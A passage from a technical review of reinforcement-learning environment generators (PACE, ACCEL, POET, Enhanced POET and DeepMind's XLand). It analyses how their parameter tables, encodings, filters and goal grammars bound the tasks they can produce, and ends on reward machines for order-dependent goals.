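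The rest of PACE is close to robust PLR, with a random generator, a store of levels and rank-based replay, so the same argument about selection applies. PACE averaged 83% on the 12 test mazes, compared with 70% for the original PLR, and this gain came entirely from choosing better among random mazes.

The maze generator's block limit has grown from 25 or 50 in 2021 to 60 in 2022 and 100 in PACE. A limit of 100 allows more than 99% of all possible wall patterns. However, the PACE generator always makes 100 placements, some of which land on occupied cells, leaving about 74 blocks on average. Nearly every maze should have between 64 and 84 blocks. Sparse mazes are still in the task space, but this generator will almost never produce one, whereas the older 0-to-60 generator often did.

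PACE's other test uses Craftax, a survival game with several floors and many kinds of enemy. For ACCEL, a Craftax level consists of the numbers that feed a terrain-noise generator, and an edit adds a little random noise to each number, so no edit can add a rule or a new kind of enemy. Editing did not help here. ACCEL's students averaged a reward of 22.7 on the test levels, compared with 25.4 for PLR, 27.7 for plain domain randomization and 31.2 for PACE.

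*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) returns to a trained teacher. The teacher observes the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels, then chooses a setting from Θ for the next round of training. Its reward is the student's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty for uneven progress. The method also trains a generative model, which saves training time by generating synthetic records of how students' scores change. It does not generate levels. The experiments use a lunar lander, the walker and mazes, each with a fixed parameter space. The researchers build the evaluation set by splitting the parameter ranges into intervals and sampling combinations of them, so the teacher's information about the student's ability is limited to the same Θ from which it chooses training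 levels.

By contrast, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues enlarged the space in 2025 by having the teacher vary the student's instructions as well as the level. But the designer still supplies the kinds of object and the forms of instruction, and no sequence of edits can add new ones.

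## POET: terrain parameters with fixed maximum values

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) generates obstacle courses for the two-legged walker that Parker-Holder and colleagues later used to test ACCEL. Like ACCEL, it creates new levels by making small changes to old ones. However, POET's designers published a maximum value for every terrain parameter and stated that mutations cannot exceed it. A year later, they replaced these parameters with a much freer encoding and compared the two systems over long runs. The comparison gives fairly direct evidence on whether a fixed encoding runs out of new tasks.

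### Mutating terrains, training walkers and moving them around

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a system that keeps a list of pairs. Each pair consists of one terrain and one agent that trains on it. The agent is a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which reads 24 sensor values and drives the motors in the walker's hips and knees. The list starts with a single pair, flat ground and an untrained network. The program then repeats three operations:

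1. Every agent takes one training step on its own terrain. The training method, evolution strategies, tries 512 randomly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well.
2. At intervals, the program tries every agent on every other terrain, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visiting agent beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
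3. At longer intervals, the program copies terrains whose agents score at least 200, mutates the copies, and adds a few of them to the list. When the list is full, the oldest pairs leave it.

The walker earns points for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting its body and using its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends. Wang and colleagues count a terrain as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

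Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) describe one exchange between two terrains in *POET*, the blog post that announced the system. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without standing up. At iteration 400 it scored 298, and the program generated a child terrain with small stumps, where a copy of the agent scored 207. That copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 the program moved the jumping agent back to the flat ground, where it replaced the shuffler, and by iteration 2,300 the flat-ground score had reached 349. When the researchers kept training the shuffler without transfers between terrains, its score rose no higher than 309.

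Transfers also affected which terrains POET could reach. Wang and colleagues set three conditions for difficulty, which were a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0, and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values for the walker's standard hard course are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. POET created and solved terrains that met all three conditions, but in three runs without transfers it solved none. The parameter space was the same in both cases, so this limit came from the search procedure.

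### The parameter table

For three of the obstacle types, two numbers set the minimum and maximum size, and the program draws each obstacle's size at random from that range.

| Parameter | Initial value | Mutation step | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stump height (lower, upper) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Gap width (lower, upper) | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| Step height (lower, upper) | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0, 5.0 |
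| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, 0 to 0.6 | random, 0 to 0.6 | 10.0 |

That makes eight parameters, the same ones the ACCEL experiments used. POET's main experiments left out the stairs and used the other five. A terrain has no obstacles of a given type until a mutation introduces them at the initial value. Each later mutation raises or lowers a value by one step, and a child terrain can have several parameters mutated at once.

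The upper end of the stump range takes (5.0 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 23 upward mutations to reach its maximum, and the upper end of the gap range takes (10.0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 23. Including the mutation that introduces the obstacle, a line of terrains can go from flat ground to the tallest stumps in 24 generations. The follow-up experiments of 2020 mutated terrains every 150 iterations. At that rate, 24 generations take 3,600 iterations, provided that every mutation goes upwards and every terrain survives. The 2019 runs lasted up to 25,200 iterations, so there was enough time to reach the maximum.

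Each end of the stump height range can take 26 values, from 0.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.2. The lower end is never above the upper end, so there are 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 possible ranges. Gap width and step height also have 351 ranges each. Stumps and gaps together have 351² = 123,201 settings, and adding the stairs, which can have nine different numbers of steps, raises this to about 389 million. This total excludes roughness, which can take any value up to its maximum.

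Most of these settings are hard. If someone drew stumps, gaps and roughness uniformly from the table, only about one terrain in 520 would stay within all three values of the standard hard course, and about 28% would meet all three of POET's conditions for difficulty. So it matters that POET starts from flat ground and makes the terrain harder from there.

### What the random seed adds

As in the ACCEL experiments, a seed determines the individual obstacles. If stump heights range from 0.4 to 2.0, one seed might put a tall stump at the start and another might put one at the end. POET gives each child terrain a new seed.

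There are therefore far more distinct courses than settings. But no seed can produce a stump taller than the range allows, or a kind of obstacle that isn't in the table. A designer can establish both limits from the table and the decoder, without looking at any courses.

The seed also doesn't affect POET's measure of novelty. To decide which new terrains to keep, the program compares each one's parameters with those of all earlier terrains and averages the distance to the five nearest. In the main experiments this comparison uses only the five obstacle parameters, so two terrains with the same ranges and roughness but different seeds are at distance zero, however different they look. The published formula also doesn't rescale the parameters, so one mutation of gap width counts for twice as much as one of stump height.

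### The filter from 50 to 300 points

A new terrain can join the list only if its agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. The program checks this first with a copy of the parent terrain's agent. It checks again after trying the other agents, because one of them may show that the terrain is too easy. (The paper gives two accounts of what happens when too many terrains pass. Its main text favours the lowest scores, while its pseudocode favours the most novel terrains, as do the later descriptions.)

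The stumpy terrain in the example above passed with a score of 207. The upper limit removes terrains that some agent has already largely mastered. A score of 300 counts as solving the standard hard course, according to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* documentation.

The lower limit is fairly lenient. A walker that falls must have earned 150 points beforehand to finish with 50, but one that stops safely in front of an obstacle needs only 50. A terrain can therefore pass the filter if an agent makes some progress on it, even if it contains an obstacle that no agent will ever get over.

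Whether POET accepts a terrain depends on which agents are available. Wang and colleagues took five difficult terrains that POET had solved and trained new agents on each from scratch. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, and the agents typically learned to stop before the obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. With only those agents, POET would have rejected all five terrains.

The 200-point requirement for parents restricts the search further. Every new terrain is one round of mutation away from a terrain on which some agent scored at least 200, which usually means the agent reached the end. To get from easy ground to stumps of 5.0, both of which the table allows, POET therefore has to find a sequence of intermediate terrains that its walkers can learn.

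### The ceiling and the walker's body

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that because the parameters have maximum values, the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. They also point out that the walker's body never changes, so it can't overcome every obstacle, such as a gap too wide for it to jump.

The walker's body seems to have limited POET more than the parameter maximums did. The researchers plotted the terrains that POET had solved on scales that end at 3.0 for stumps, 8.0 for gaps and 8.0 for roughness, well below the table's maximums of 5.0, 10.0 and 10.0. They don't explain how they chose the scales. If these values are roughly the largest that the walkers managed, the solvable part of the space contains at most 136 stump ranges and 231 gap ranges, which make 31,416 combinations, or about a quarter of the 123,201 in the table. The true share is probably smaller, since high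 stumps and wide gaps are harder together than separately.

Raising the table's maximum stump height to 6.0 would therefore probably have changed nothing, though longer legs might have made a difference. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) let the legs evolve to be up to 75% larger or smaller, while keeping the same terrain maxima and score filter. POET's changing terrains helped preserve a wider variety of bodies than training on flat ground alone. But the runs were too short to produce very difficult terrain, so they don't show how much harder a terrain a better body could cross.

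### Enhanced POET: a network that draws the ground

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the table with a small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, to draw each terrain. The network takes a horizontal position x and returns the ground height y at that point. The decoder runs it at each position along the course and joins up the heights. A separate network controls the walker.

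Mutations can change the network's weights or add or remove nodes and connections. A new network has no hidden nodes and usually produces flat or sloping ground. Each added node applies a simple function, such as a sine or a square. A single sine node gives regular hills, while squaring x first gives hills that become narrower along the course, as in y = sin(x²). The network can keep growing, so the parameter space has no fixed number of dimensions and no parameter that sets a maximum obstacle height.

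In a blog post about the same work, also titled *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) call the old encoding "intrinsically capped" and say the new one could in theory express any possible landscape. This is true only of landscapes with a single height at each x position. The network cannot generate a tunnel, an overhang or a platform above the ground, because each needs two or more surfaces at the same x position.

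The change of encoding required a new measure of novelty. Two networks of different sizes have no common list of parameters to compare, so the program compares how the agents perform on the terrains:

1. It tests all current and archived agents on a terrain.
2. It clips very low and very high scores, which carry little information about learning.
3. It replaces the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
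4. It measures the distance between the lists of ranks for two terrains.

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. On flat ground A does best, followed by B and C, which gives the ranks (0.5, 0, −0.5). On bumpy ground C does best, followed by A and B, which gives (0, −0.5, 0.5). The distance between the two terrains is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.22. If a second bumpy terrain had much larger bumps but the agents finished in the same order as on flat ground, its distance from flat ground would be zero, although the old measure would have counted the larger bumps as new.

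Transfers also became harder. To replace a terrain's current agent, an agent from another terrain now has to beat the best of the current agent's five most recent scores, both before and after a training step on the new terrain.

### Counting new terrains that agents solve

To compare the two systems, Wang and colleagues introduced a running total called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain adds one to the total if it meets two conditions:

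- When the program creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones.
- Some agent in the system eventually solves it.

The total includes only new terrains that are solvable but that no earlier agent can cross. It can never fall, and it levels off when the system stops producing such terrains.

The researchers ran each system five times, with a standard run length of 60,000 iterations. The two totals grew at a similar rate at first. The original POET's total levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's kept rising until the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

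The later terrains appear to be more than trivial variations that inflate the total. Wang and colleagues took 15 terrains from the early, middle and late parts of the Enhanced POET runs and tested two standard training methods on them with as much computation as POET had used. Neither method solved any of the late terrains directly. A curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to its full height also did much worse than POET.

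Wang and colleagues conclude that the original POET gradually ran out of new environments because of its limited encoding. It seems to have run out of settings that posed a new challenge. Once some agent can comfortably cross stumps of 2.0, a terrain with stumps of 1.8 adds nothing to the total, and neither does one with stumps too tall for the walker to get over. POET can't have run out of settings altogether. At 512 children per round and one round every 150 iterations, it would have generated about 68,000 candidates by iteration 20,000, fewer than the 123,201 combinations of stump and gap ranges, even before counting roughness.

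Slow training is a less likely explanation for the original POET's plateau. Its total stayed roughly level for about 40,000 iterations, some 18 times the average that agents needed to solve its hardest class of terrain. In the 2019 runs, that average was 2,178 iterations for terrains that met all three difficulty conditions, compared with 638 for terrains that met one. Wang and colleagues said that Enhanced POET slowed slightly because harder terrains take longer to solve. They did not show data for this explanation, but the 2019 averages support it.

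### How much of the difference comes from the encoding

Enhanced POET changed the encoding, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so the long comparison alone can't show which change mattered. Wang and colleagues also tested the novelty measure and the transfer rule separately on the old encoding.

| Encoding | Novelty measure | Transfer rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | Old | Total levels off after about 20,000 iterations |
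| Old | New | Old | Same diversity and difficulty, for 82% more computation |
| Old | Old | New | Same diversity and difficulty, for 20% less computation |
| New | New | New | Total still rising at 60,000 iterations |

On the old encoding, neither algorithmic change led to harder or more varied terrains. One increased computation by 82% and the other reduced it by 20%, so if the two effects multiply, the enhanced algorithm would need about 45% more computation. The algorithmic changes alone would therefore probably not have kept the original's total rising.

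The separate tests don't quite establish that the encoding was responsible, because they measured the share of terrains in each difficulty class rather than the running total over 60,000 iterations. The paper also has no run that combines the old encoding with both algorithmic changes. If the total also levelled off in such a run, there would be little doubt that the encoding was responsible. The new encoding can't be tested with the old novelty measure, which works only if every terrain has the same list of parameters. The algorithmic changes did contribute in this respect, because POET could not have used the network encoding without a new measure of novelty.

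The agents can also cause the total to level off. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) ran Enhanced POET with half as many active terrains and its usual controller, which has two layers of 40 units. The total began to grow more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. A controller with two layers of 20 units did much worse, while controllers that could add nodes during training kept the total rising steadily. These results come from only two runs of each version, and the growing controllers also used a different training method, so their advantage may not come entirely from their size. Comparing the two fixed controllers is cleaner, and suggests that a small network can limit the total even when the encoding can still produce many more terrains.

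Wang and colleagues used the same controller for both systems, so controller size can't by itself explain why the original POET levelled off and Enhanced POET didn't. It could still have contributed. With the old encoding, the main way to make a terrain harder is to make its obstacles larger or the ground rougher, and eventually the walker can't cross it. With the new encoding, the system can also change the shape of the ground while keeping its height manageable. The original most plausibly levelled off because its walkers had learned what they could from the few kinds of obstacle its encoding could produce.

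### What the new encoding left unchanged

Enhanced POET keeps the original walker, with its joints and sensors, and the time limit of 2,000 steps. It also keeps the reward function, so every task is still to walk from left to right without falling. No network, however large, can produce a terrain with a door, an opponent or a second goal. The new encoding removed the limits on obstacle size and shape but kept the limits on the kind of task. It also removed the guarantee that no stump is taller than 5.0, which matters to anyone who wants to use the parameter space as a safeguard.

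Wang and colleagues expect the new system to level off eventually too, once it can generate no new terrain that the walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the obstacle-course domain and describe the algorithm itself as arguably unbounded. Even so, the algorithm can keep producing new tasks only for as long as the environment allows them.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a similar prediction using a formal definition. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as terrains, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

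- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable is always still to come.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes each later artifact easier to predict.

No single run with a fixed table can satisfy the novelty condition forever. A computer stores each parameter and seed with limited precision, so the table allows only a finite number of terrains. For an observer who stopped learning at time t, each terrain has a fixed prediction error. One of the terrains that appear after t must therefore have the largest error, and no terrain after it can have a larger one. The same argument applies to Enhanced POET if the simulator stores each course as a finite list of heights.

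This argument doesn't help predict when a real system will level off, because the number of possible terrains is far larger than any run could include. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define finite open-endedness, in which the two conditions hold up to some time horizon. The original POET's horizon was probably around 20,000 iterations, if the running total is a reasonable proxy for what an observer would find new.

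Hughes and colleagues call the environment parameterization the key limitation on POET, and expect POET to plateau once the agent can solve all possible terrains. The experiments suggest that the plateau comes sooner. The original POET levelled off even though the walker probably could not cross many of the terrains its parameter table allowed. The plateau also does not require a single agent that can solve everything. In one Enhanced POET run, Wang and colleagues tested the agents on the first 80 terrains and found that most were specialists, with limited success even on terrains older than their own. For POET to plateau, it is enough that the agents have collectively learned to cross every terrain their bodies and networks allow.

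Researchers still use the table. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) trains the walker with the eight-parameter version and sets its own difficulty thresholds, because eight parameters allow more complex levels than five. Adding stairs lets a teacher vary the terrain in more ways, but someone must still choose a range for each of the eight parameters in advance.

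## XLand: a grammar of goals and worlds

Most of the generators described so far vary the layout of a level but not the objective, which is always to reach a goal square or to walk to the right without falling. XLand, a three-dimensional game built by the AI laboratory DeepMind, varies both. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe a small formal language for goals and put the number of possible two-player games at more than 10³⁷, a figure that turns out to be too low. But these games reward a player only for the current state of the world, which excludes some very simple games.

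### What makes up a task

A task in XLand combines a world, one goal for each player, and a policy for every player except the student:

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Here w is the world, gᵢ is the goal of player i, and πᵢ is the policy that controls player i. The student is player 1, and the experiments use at most three players. Each player sees the world from its own viewpoint and receives its own goal as an input, but not the other players' goals. The student's policy also doesn't receive its reward as an input.

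Co-players can change a task a great deal, even when the world and the goals stay the same. Suppose the student and a co-player share the goal "hold a purple sphere or hold a yellow sphere". If the co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the student should probably go for the yellow one. If the co-player attacks on sight, the student may do better to stay hidden at first.

XLand goes beyond Dennis and colleagues' definition of an underspecified environment, in which every level has the same reward function. It also varies the co-players, and no configuration file could list every option because a co-player can be any policy. In practice, training began with a pool of two co-players, one that never moves and one that acts at random. The researchers added the best agent to the pool after each of the first four generations, but the rules for building worlds and goals stayed the same.

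### How the generator builds a world

A world is the starting state of the simulation: a fixed landscape, some movable objects, and the players. The landscape is a grid of tiles. A tile can be flat floor at one of six heights, a ramp facing one of four ways, or a diagonal piece in one of four orientations. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills the grid:

1. It picks a cell and chooses a tile from those still allowed there.
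2. It updates the tiles allowed in the other cells, using rules about which tiles can connect.
3. It repeats this until every cell has a tile.

The largest connected region of floor becomes the playable area. The program then stretches the tiles at random, varies the lighting and sometimes mirrors the landscape.

Objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow), four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab) and various sizes. A network with fixed weights, of the same kind that draws the ground in Enhanced POET, gives the probability of an object starting at each point. Each player gets one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting place. The generator can also adjust a world to a game so that the playable area contains every object and floor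 colour used in the goals.

The connection rules exclude some tasks. Ramps always link the levels in training worlds, and no training world has a pit that a player can enter but not leave. This is an implicit task bound: the rules concern how tiles fit together, but they also mean that no training task punishes a player for walking into a trap. (In a hand-built test world with a chasm, the trained agents fell in and got stuck.)

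To estimate how many landscapes fit on a grid of 9 by 9 tiles, Stooke and colleagues took every other tile in each direction, which leaves 25, and gave each one of the six heights. They sampled 200,000 such arrangements. In about 0.07% of them, a player using ramps and drops could get from any tile to any other, and each of these can be extended to at least one valid full-size landscape. The lower bound is therefore

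6²⁵ × 0.0007 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" reports more than 10¹⁶ layouts after correcting for the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Dividing by eight gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵, so the published number appears to be uncorrected. The discrepancy matters little, because the method counts only one way of filling in the missing tiles and the true number is probably far higher. The paper's upper bound, which ignores the connection rules, works out to about 2 × 10¹⁴⁰.

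The worlds used in the experiments mostly came from a search through this space. The search started with an open room and an agent whose only goal was to get near a yellow cube. At intervals the program altered an existing world and let the agent play it 100 times. It kept the new world if the agent succeeded at least once but in fewer than half of the attempts. The researchers collected worlds from all stages of the search, so the collection runs from simple to complex. The generator could also build worlds with a central island or door-like bottlenecks, but a search for places where it is moderately hard to find a cube seldom produced them, so the researchers had to add them.

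### Goals as alternatives made of conditions

The basic unit of a goal is a predicate, a statement about the current state that is either true or false. XLand has four relations for building predicates. *Near* is true when two things are within one metre. *On* is true when a player or object touches the top of a floor of a given colour. *Hold* is true when a player carries an object with its beam. *See* is true for a player when something is in its field of view, and for two objects when nothing blocks the line between their centres. A goal can also use the negation of any predicate.

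Stooke and colleagues list 212 predicates before negation:

| Relation | What it can connect | Predicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hold | 2 players with 9 objects | 18 |
| near | 36 pairs of objects, and 2 players with 9 objects | 54 |
| see | 36 pairs of objects, 36 player–object combinations, 2 between players | 74 |
| on | 11 players and objects with 6 floor colours | 66 |

The "two players" are *me* and *opponent*, and the nine objects exclude the slab. The paper's text gives the number of floor colours as five but lists six: blue, brown, grey, olive, orange and white. The total of 212 predicates requires all six, since five would give 201.

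A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates that must all be true at once. The player earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which at least one option is satisfied, and 0 otherwise:

r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

where s is the current state and φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if predicate j of option i is true in that state. The minimum acts as "and", because a single false predicate makes it 0. The maximum acts as "or".

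One example goal is "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding it". If the player is empty-handed beside the yellow sphere, with an empty-handed opponent in view, the first option gives min(0, 1) = 0, the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, and the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the second option and the reward both drop to 0.

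Hide and seek needs only one predicate per player:

- seeker: see(me, opponent)
- hider: not(see(opponent, me))

For the hider, *opponent* means the seeker, so exactly one of them gets the reward at every step. An episode lasts 900 steps. If the seeker has the hider in view for 200 of them, the seeker earns 200 and the hider 700, ignoring discounting. Stooke and colleagues take every combination of true and false predicates that rewards at least one player, and define a game's competitiveness as the fraction of these in which another player gets no reward. Hide and seek scores 1, the maximum, while a game in which both players try to bring a yellow pyramid near a yellow sphere scores 0.

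Given enough options, this form can express any rule that rewards some combinations of these predicates and not others. In this sense the grammar is complete, but only for statements about the present that use those 212 predicates.

### Checking the number of games

Stooke and colleagues prove bounds on the number of games that differ in what they reward. For goals with three options of three predicates each, the bounds are

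C(a/2 − 3, 3) · C(a/2 − 6, 3) · C(a/2 − 9, 3) · 2⁹ / 3! ≤ goals ≤ C(a, 3)³

where a is the number of predicates and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The factor 2⁹ is there because each of the nine predicates can appear plain or negated. Squaring both sides gives the bounds for two-player games, except that the lower one is also halved because the order of the players doesn't matter.

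Their text uses a = 200 and reports more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ games. The formula doesn't give those numbers:

| Value of a | Goals | Two-player games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10³⁶ |
| 212 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 424 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ to 4 × 10⁴² |

With a = 200, even the upper bound on the number of games is below 10³⁷. The published numbers appear to be the upper bounds for a = 212, and an upper bound doesn't justify saying "more than".

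The correct value of a is 424, not 212. The proof in the appendix to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* counts the ways to choose from a/2 predicates and then negate any of those chosen, so a has to include the negations. The list of 212 does not include them. The claim in the text is therefore true, but it understates the number of games by a factor of at least 2,000.

The proof has a small gap as well, though the lower bound still holds. To show that two goals differ, the proof takes an option that only one of them contains and picks a state where that option's predicates are true and all others are false. But the other goal might contain an option made entirely of negations, which that state would also satisfy. Setting the remaining predicates to make each of the other goal's options false closes the gap, and this is always possible because the proof only counts goals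 in which no predicate appears twice.

The bounds also assume that any combination of predicates can occur, but some combinations are physically impossible. For example, a player presumably can't hold two objects with one beam. That conflict affects fewer than 1% of the goals, so it barely changes the count. There are surely others, so the totals are best read as rough estimates.

### The much smaller set of games used in the experiments

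None of the games used to derive the lower bound could appear in the evaluation set, because each has nine different predicates in every goal, while Stooke and colleagues limited evaluation games to six different predicates across all the players' goals. They also allowed at most three options per goal and three predicates per option. They set these limits so that people could understand the games quickly. A similar procedure produced the training games.

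These limits shrink the space enormously. Six predicates allow 232 different options, and choosing one to three of them gives about 2.1 million goals. There are about 1.2 × 10¹¹ ways to choose six predicates from 212. So the limits allow at most

1.2 × 10¹¹ × (2.1 × 10⁶)² ≈ 5 × 10²³

two-player games, less than one for every 10¹⁶ in the lower bound above. This is still far more than any agent could play. But somebody who wants to know what tasks an agent might have met should start from the limits on the generator, since the headline number counts a different set of games.

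The generator narrows the range of goals further by drawing three predicates at random and making the other three by recolouring the objects in them, so that "hold the purple cube" might be paired with "hold the black cube". It repeats the recolouring until all six predicates differ. The published procedure would never finish if it drew "see the opponent", which has no object to recolour. Since the researchers mention training games with that goal, their code must handle this case differently.

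Purely random goals almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the program edits the goals step by step towards target levels of competitiveness and balance between the players. It discards trivial games, in which a player gets the same reward whatever it does.

Each generated training task then has to pass a filter. The program runs the student ten times on the task, and runs a control policy that acts at random ten times. It keeps the task only if the results pass three tests. With example thresholds from the paper, they are:

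1. The student scores more than 450 in none of its attempts, so it hasn't already mastered the task.
2. The student beats the control policy by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, so its actions make a difference.
3. The control policy averages less than 5, so the task needs some skill.

Suppose the goal is to be near a purple sphere. If the sphere starts right beside the player, the control policy will probably collect plenty of reward by accident, and the task fails the third test. If the sphere is so well hidden that the student finds it in only six attempts out of ten, the task fails the second. That is quite strict, since such a task might be good practice. The thresholds are therefore adjustable. The researchers trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a better one whose thresholds they had changed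 slightly.

In an experiment modelled on the third generation, removing the filter cut the score at the 10th percentile of test tasks by about 65%. In the main runs, later generations trained on more competitive games with fewer options and stronger co-players, although nobody had programmed a preference for any of these. As with prioritized level replay, the filter can only choose among the tasks that the generator proposes. Changing its thresholds, even across the full range of possible scores, cannot add a predicate to the grammar.

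According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. That is a tiny fraction of even the smaller total of 5 × 10²³. The good test results therefore depended on generalization from a few games to many similar ones, and the size of the full space contributed little directly.

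### Why a vast space can still be narrow

Most of the size comes from combining the same few relations with different objects. Adding a fourth colour would increase the number of objects that goals can mention from 9 to 12, and the number of predicates from 212 to 314. The lower bound on the number of goals would rise by a factor of about 38, and the lower bound on two-player games by a factor of more than 1,400, but no player would have to do anything new. Stooke and colleagues expect colour to have a negligible effect on difficulty, and treat holding a yellow sphere as just as hard as holding a purple one.

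Now suppose they instead allowed goals of the form "make this predicate true, and then that one". With 212 predicates there are 212 × 211 = 44,732 such pairs, far fewer than 10²⁰. The extra colour would add many more games, but the ordered pairs would require the player to keep track of what it has already done, which no existing goal rewards directly. The number of games measures only how many combinations the grammar allows, so a designer who wants to know what kinds of task are possible has to examine the grammar's vocabulary.

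That vocabulary also has less obvious gaps. Worlds contain slabs, and one agent used a slab as a ramp, but goals can't refer to them. There is no predicate for two players being near each other, so no goal can directly reward a player for following an opponent closely or keeping its distance. In a three-player game, *opponent* means either of the other players, so a goal can't single one out. Goals can't refer to an object's size, a player's speed or the clock. The example game Capture the Cube uses a red floor, but red isn't in the paper's list of six colours.

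The gaps can be useful to a designer who wants to exclude something. No predicate refers to the tagging gadget, so the designer can tell, without checking all 10⁴⁰ games, that none of them directly rewards a player for using it. The gap limits only what a goal can reward, so a player may still tag an opponent to get at a cube.

The grammar can also express goals that a player can't achieve without the opponent's cooperation, such as "The opponent holds the purple cube." Stooke and colleagues found that most of the few per cent of test tasks on which their agents never scored had goals of this sort. The training filter would normally reject such tasks, since the student can't beat the control policy on them.

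### No goal can reward an order of events

A designer might want a player to hold the black cube first and the purple cube afterwards. Let A be a state in which the player holds the black cube and B a state in which it holds the purple one, with every other predicate the same. A goal must assign each state a reward of 0 or 1, so an episode that spends ten steps in A and then ten in B earns the same total reward as one that spends ten steps in B and then ten in A.

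- If A and B have the same reward, both episodes earn the same return, so the order makes no difference.
- If only A is rewarded, the player does better by holding the black cube for all twenty steps.
- If only B is rewarded, it does better by holding the purple cube for all twenty steps.

No goal makes "black, then purple" the best choice. Adding options doesn't change this, because every goal still falls under one of these cases. Discounting makes early rewards worth more, but it doesn't help either, because it affects both orders equally in the first case and leaves the better choice unchanged in the other two.

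The same argument applies to counting events. A goal can't reward a player on its third visit to the blue floor but not on its second if the predicates are the same both times. The total reward does depend on how many steps the player spends in rewarded states, but more steps always increase it, so the grammar can't express a goal of exactly three visits. It also can't express the playground version of hide and seek in which the seeker has to wait before starting to look.

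A goal can still favor doing things in a certain order. Consider "the black cube is on the blue floor and I am holding the purple cube". A player with one beam will usually have to carry the black cube to the blue floor before it picks up the purple one. The layout can also impose an order, for example if the player needs to find a ramp before it can reach an object. But the reward would be the same if the black cube had started on the blue floor or if a co-player had put it there.

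There was one exception during training, and it came from outside the grammar. For the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual reward with

|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

where rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t. This pays the agent whenever its goal switches from unsatisfied to satisfied or back again, so it depends on two successive states. An agent with the goal "hold the purple cube" would earn reward by picking the cube up, putting it down and picking it up again. The aim was to encourage exploration, and it worked, since agents trained this way managed to score on many more tasks. Nothing in the list of goals would have told a reader that some agents had trained on this objective. The same predicates and options give a different task when a developer changes the formula that turns them into rewards.

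The standard reward in reinforcement learning is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action. The limits of such rewards apply beyond XLand. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that each of three ways of defining a task includes some tasks that no Markovian reward can express in a given environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions under which such rewards can express several objectives at once, or an attitude to risk. XLand's goals are more restricted than Markovian rewards in general, because they take only the values 0 and 1 and depend on the state only through the predicates.

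The usual remedy is to give the reward function a memory. A reward machine is a small diagram of states, separate from the state of the world, that moves from one to another as predicates become true. For the two cubes it needs three states:

1. It starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the player holds the black cube.
2. From u₁ it moves to u₂ when the player holds the purple cube, and pays a reward of 1.
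3. It stays in u₂ and pays nothing more.

Holding the purple cube while the machine is in u₀ has no effect, so the order now matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a longer example in which an agent must find equipment, then platinum or gold, then a marketplace, and gets no reward if it breaks the order. As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, the machine's state summarizes the history of the task, so the reward becomes Markovian again once the agent tracks both the world and the machine.

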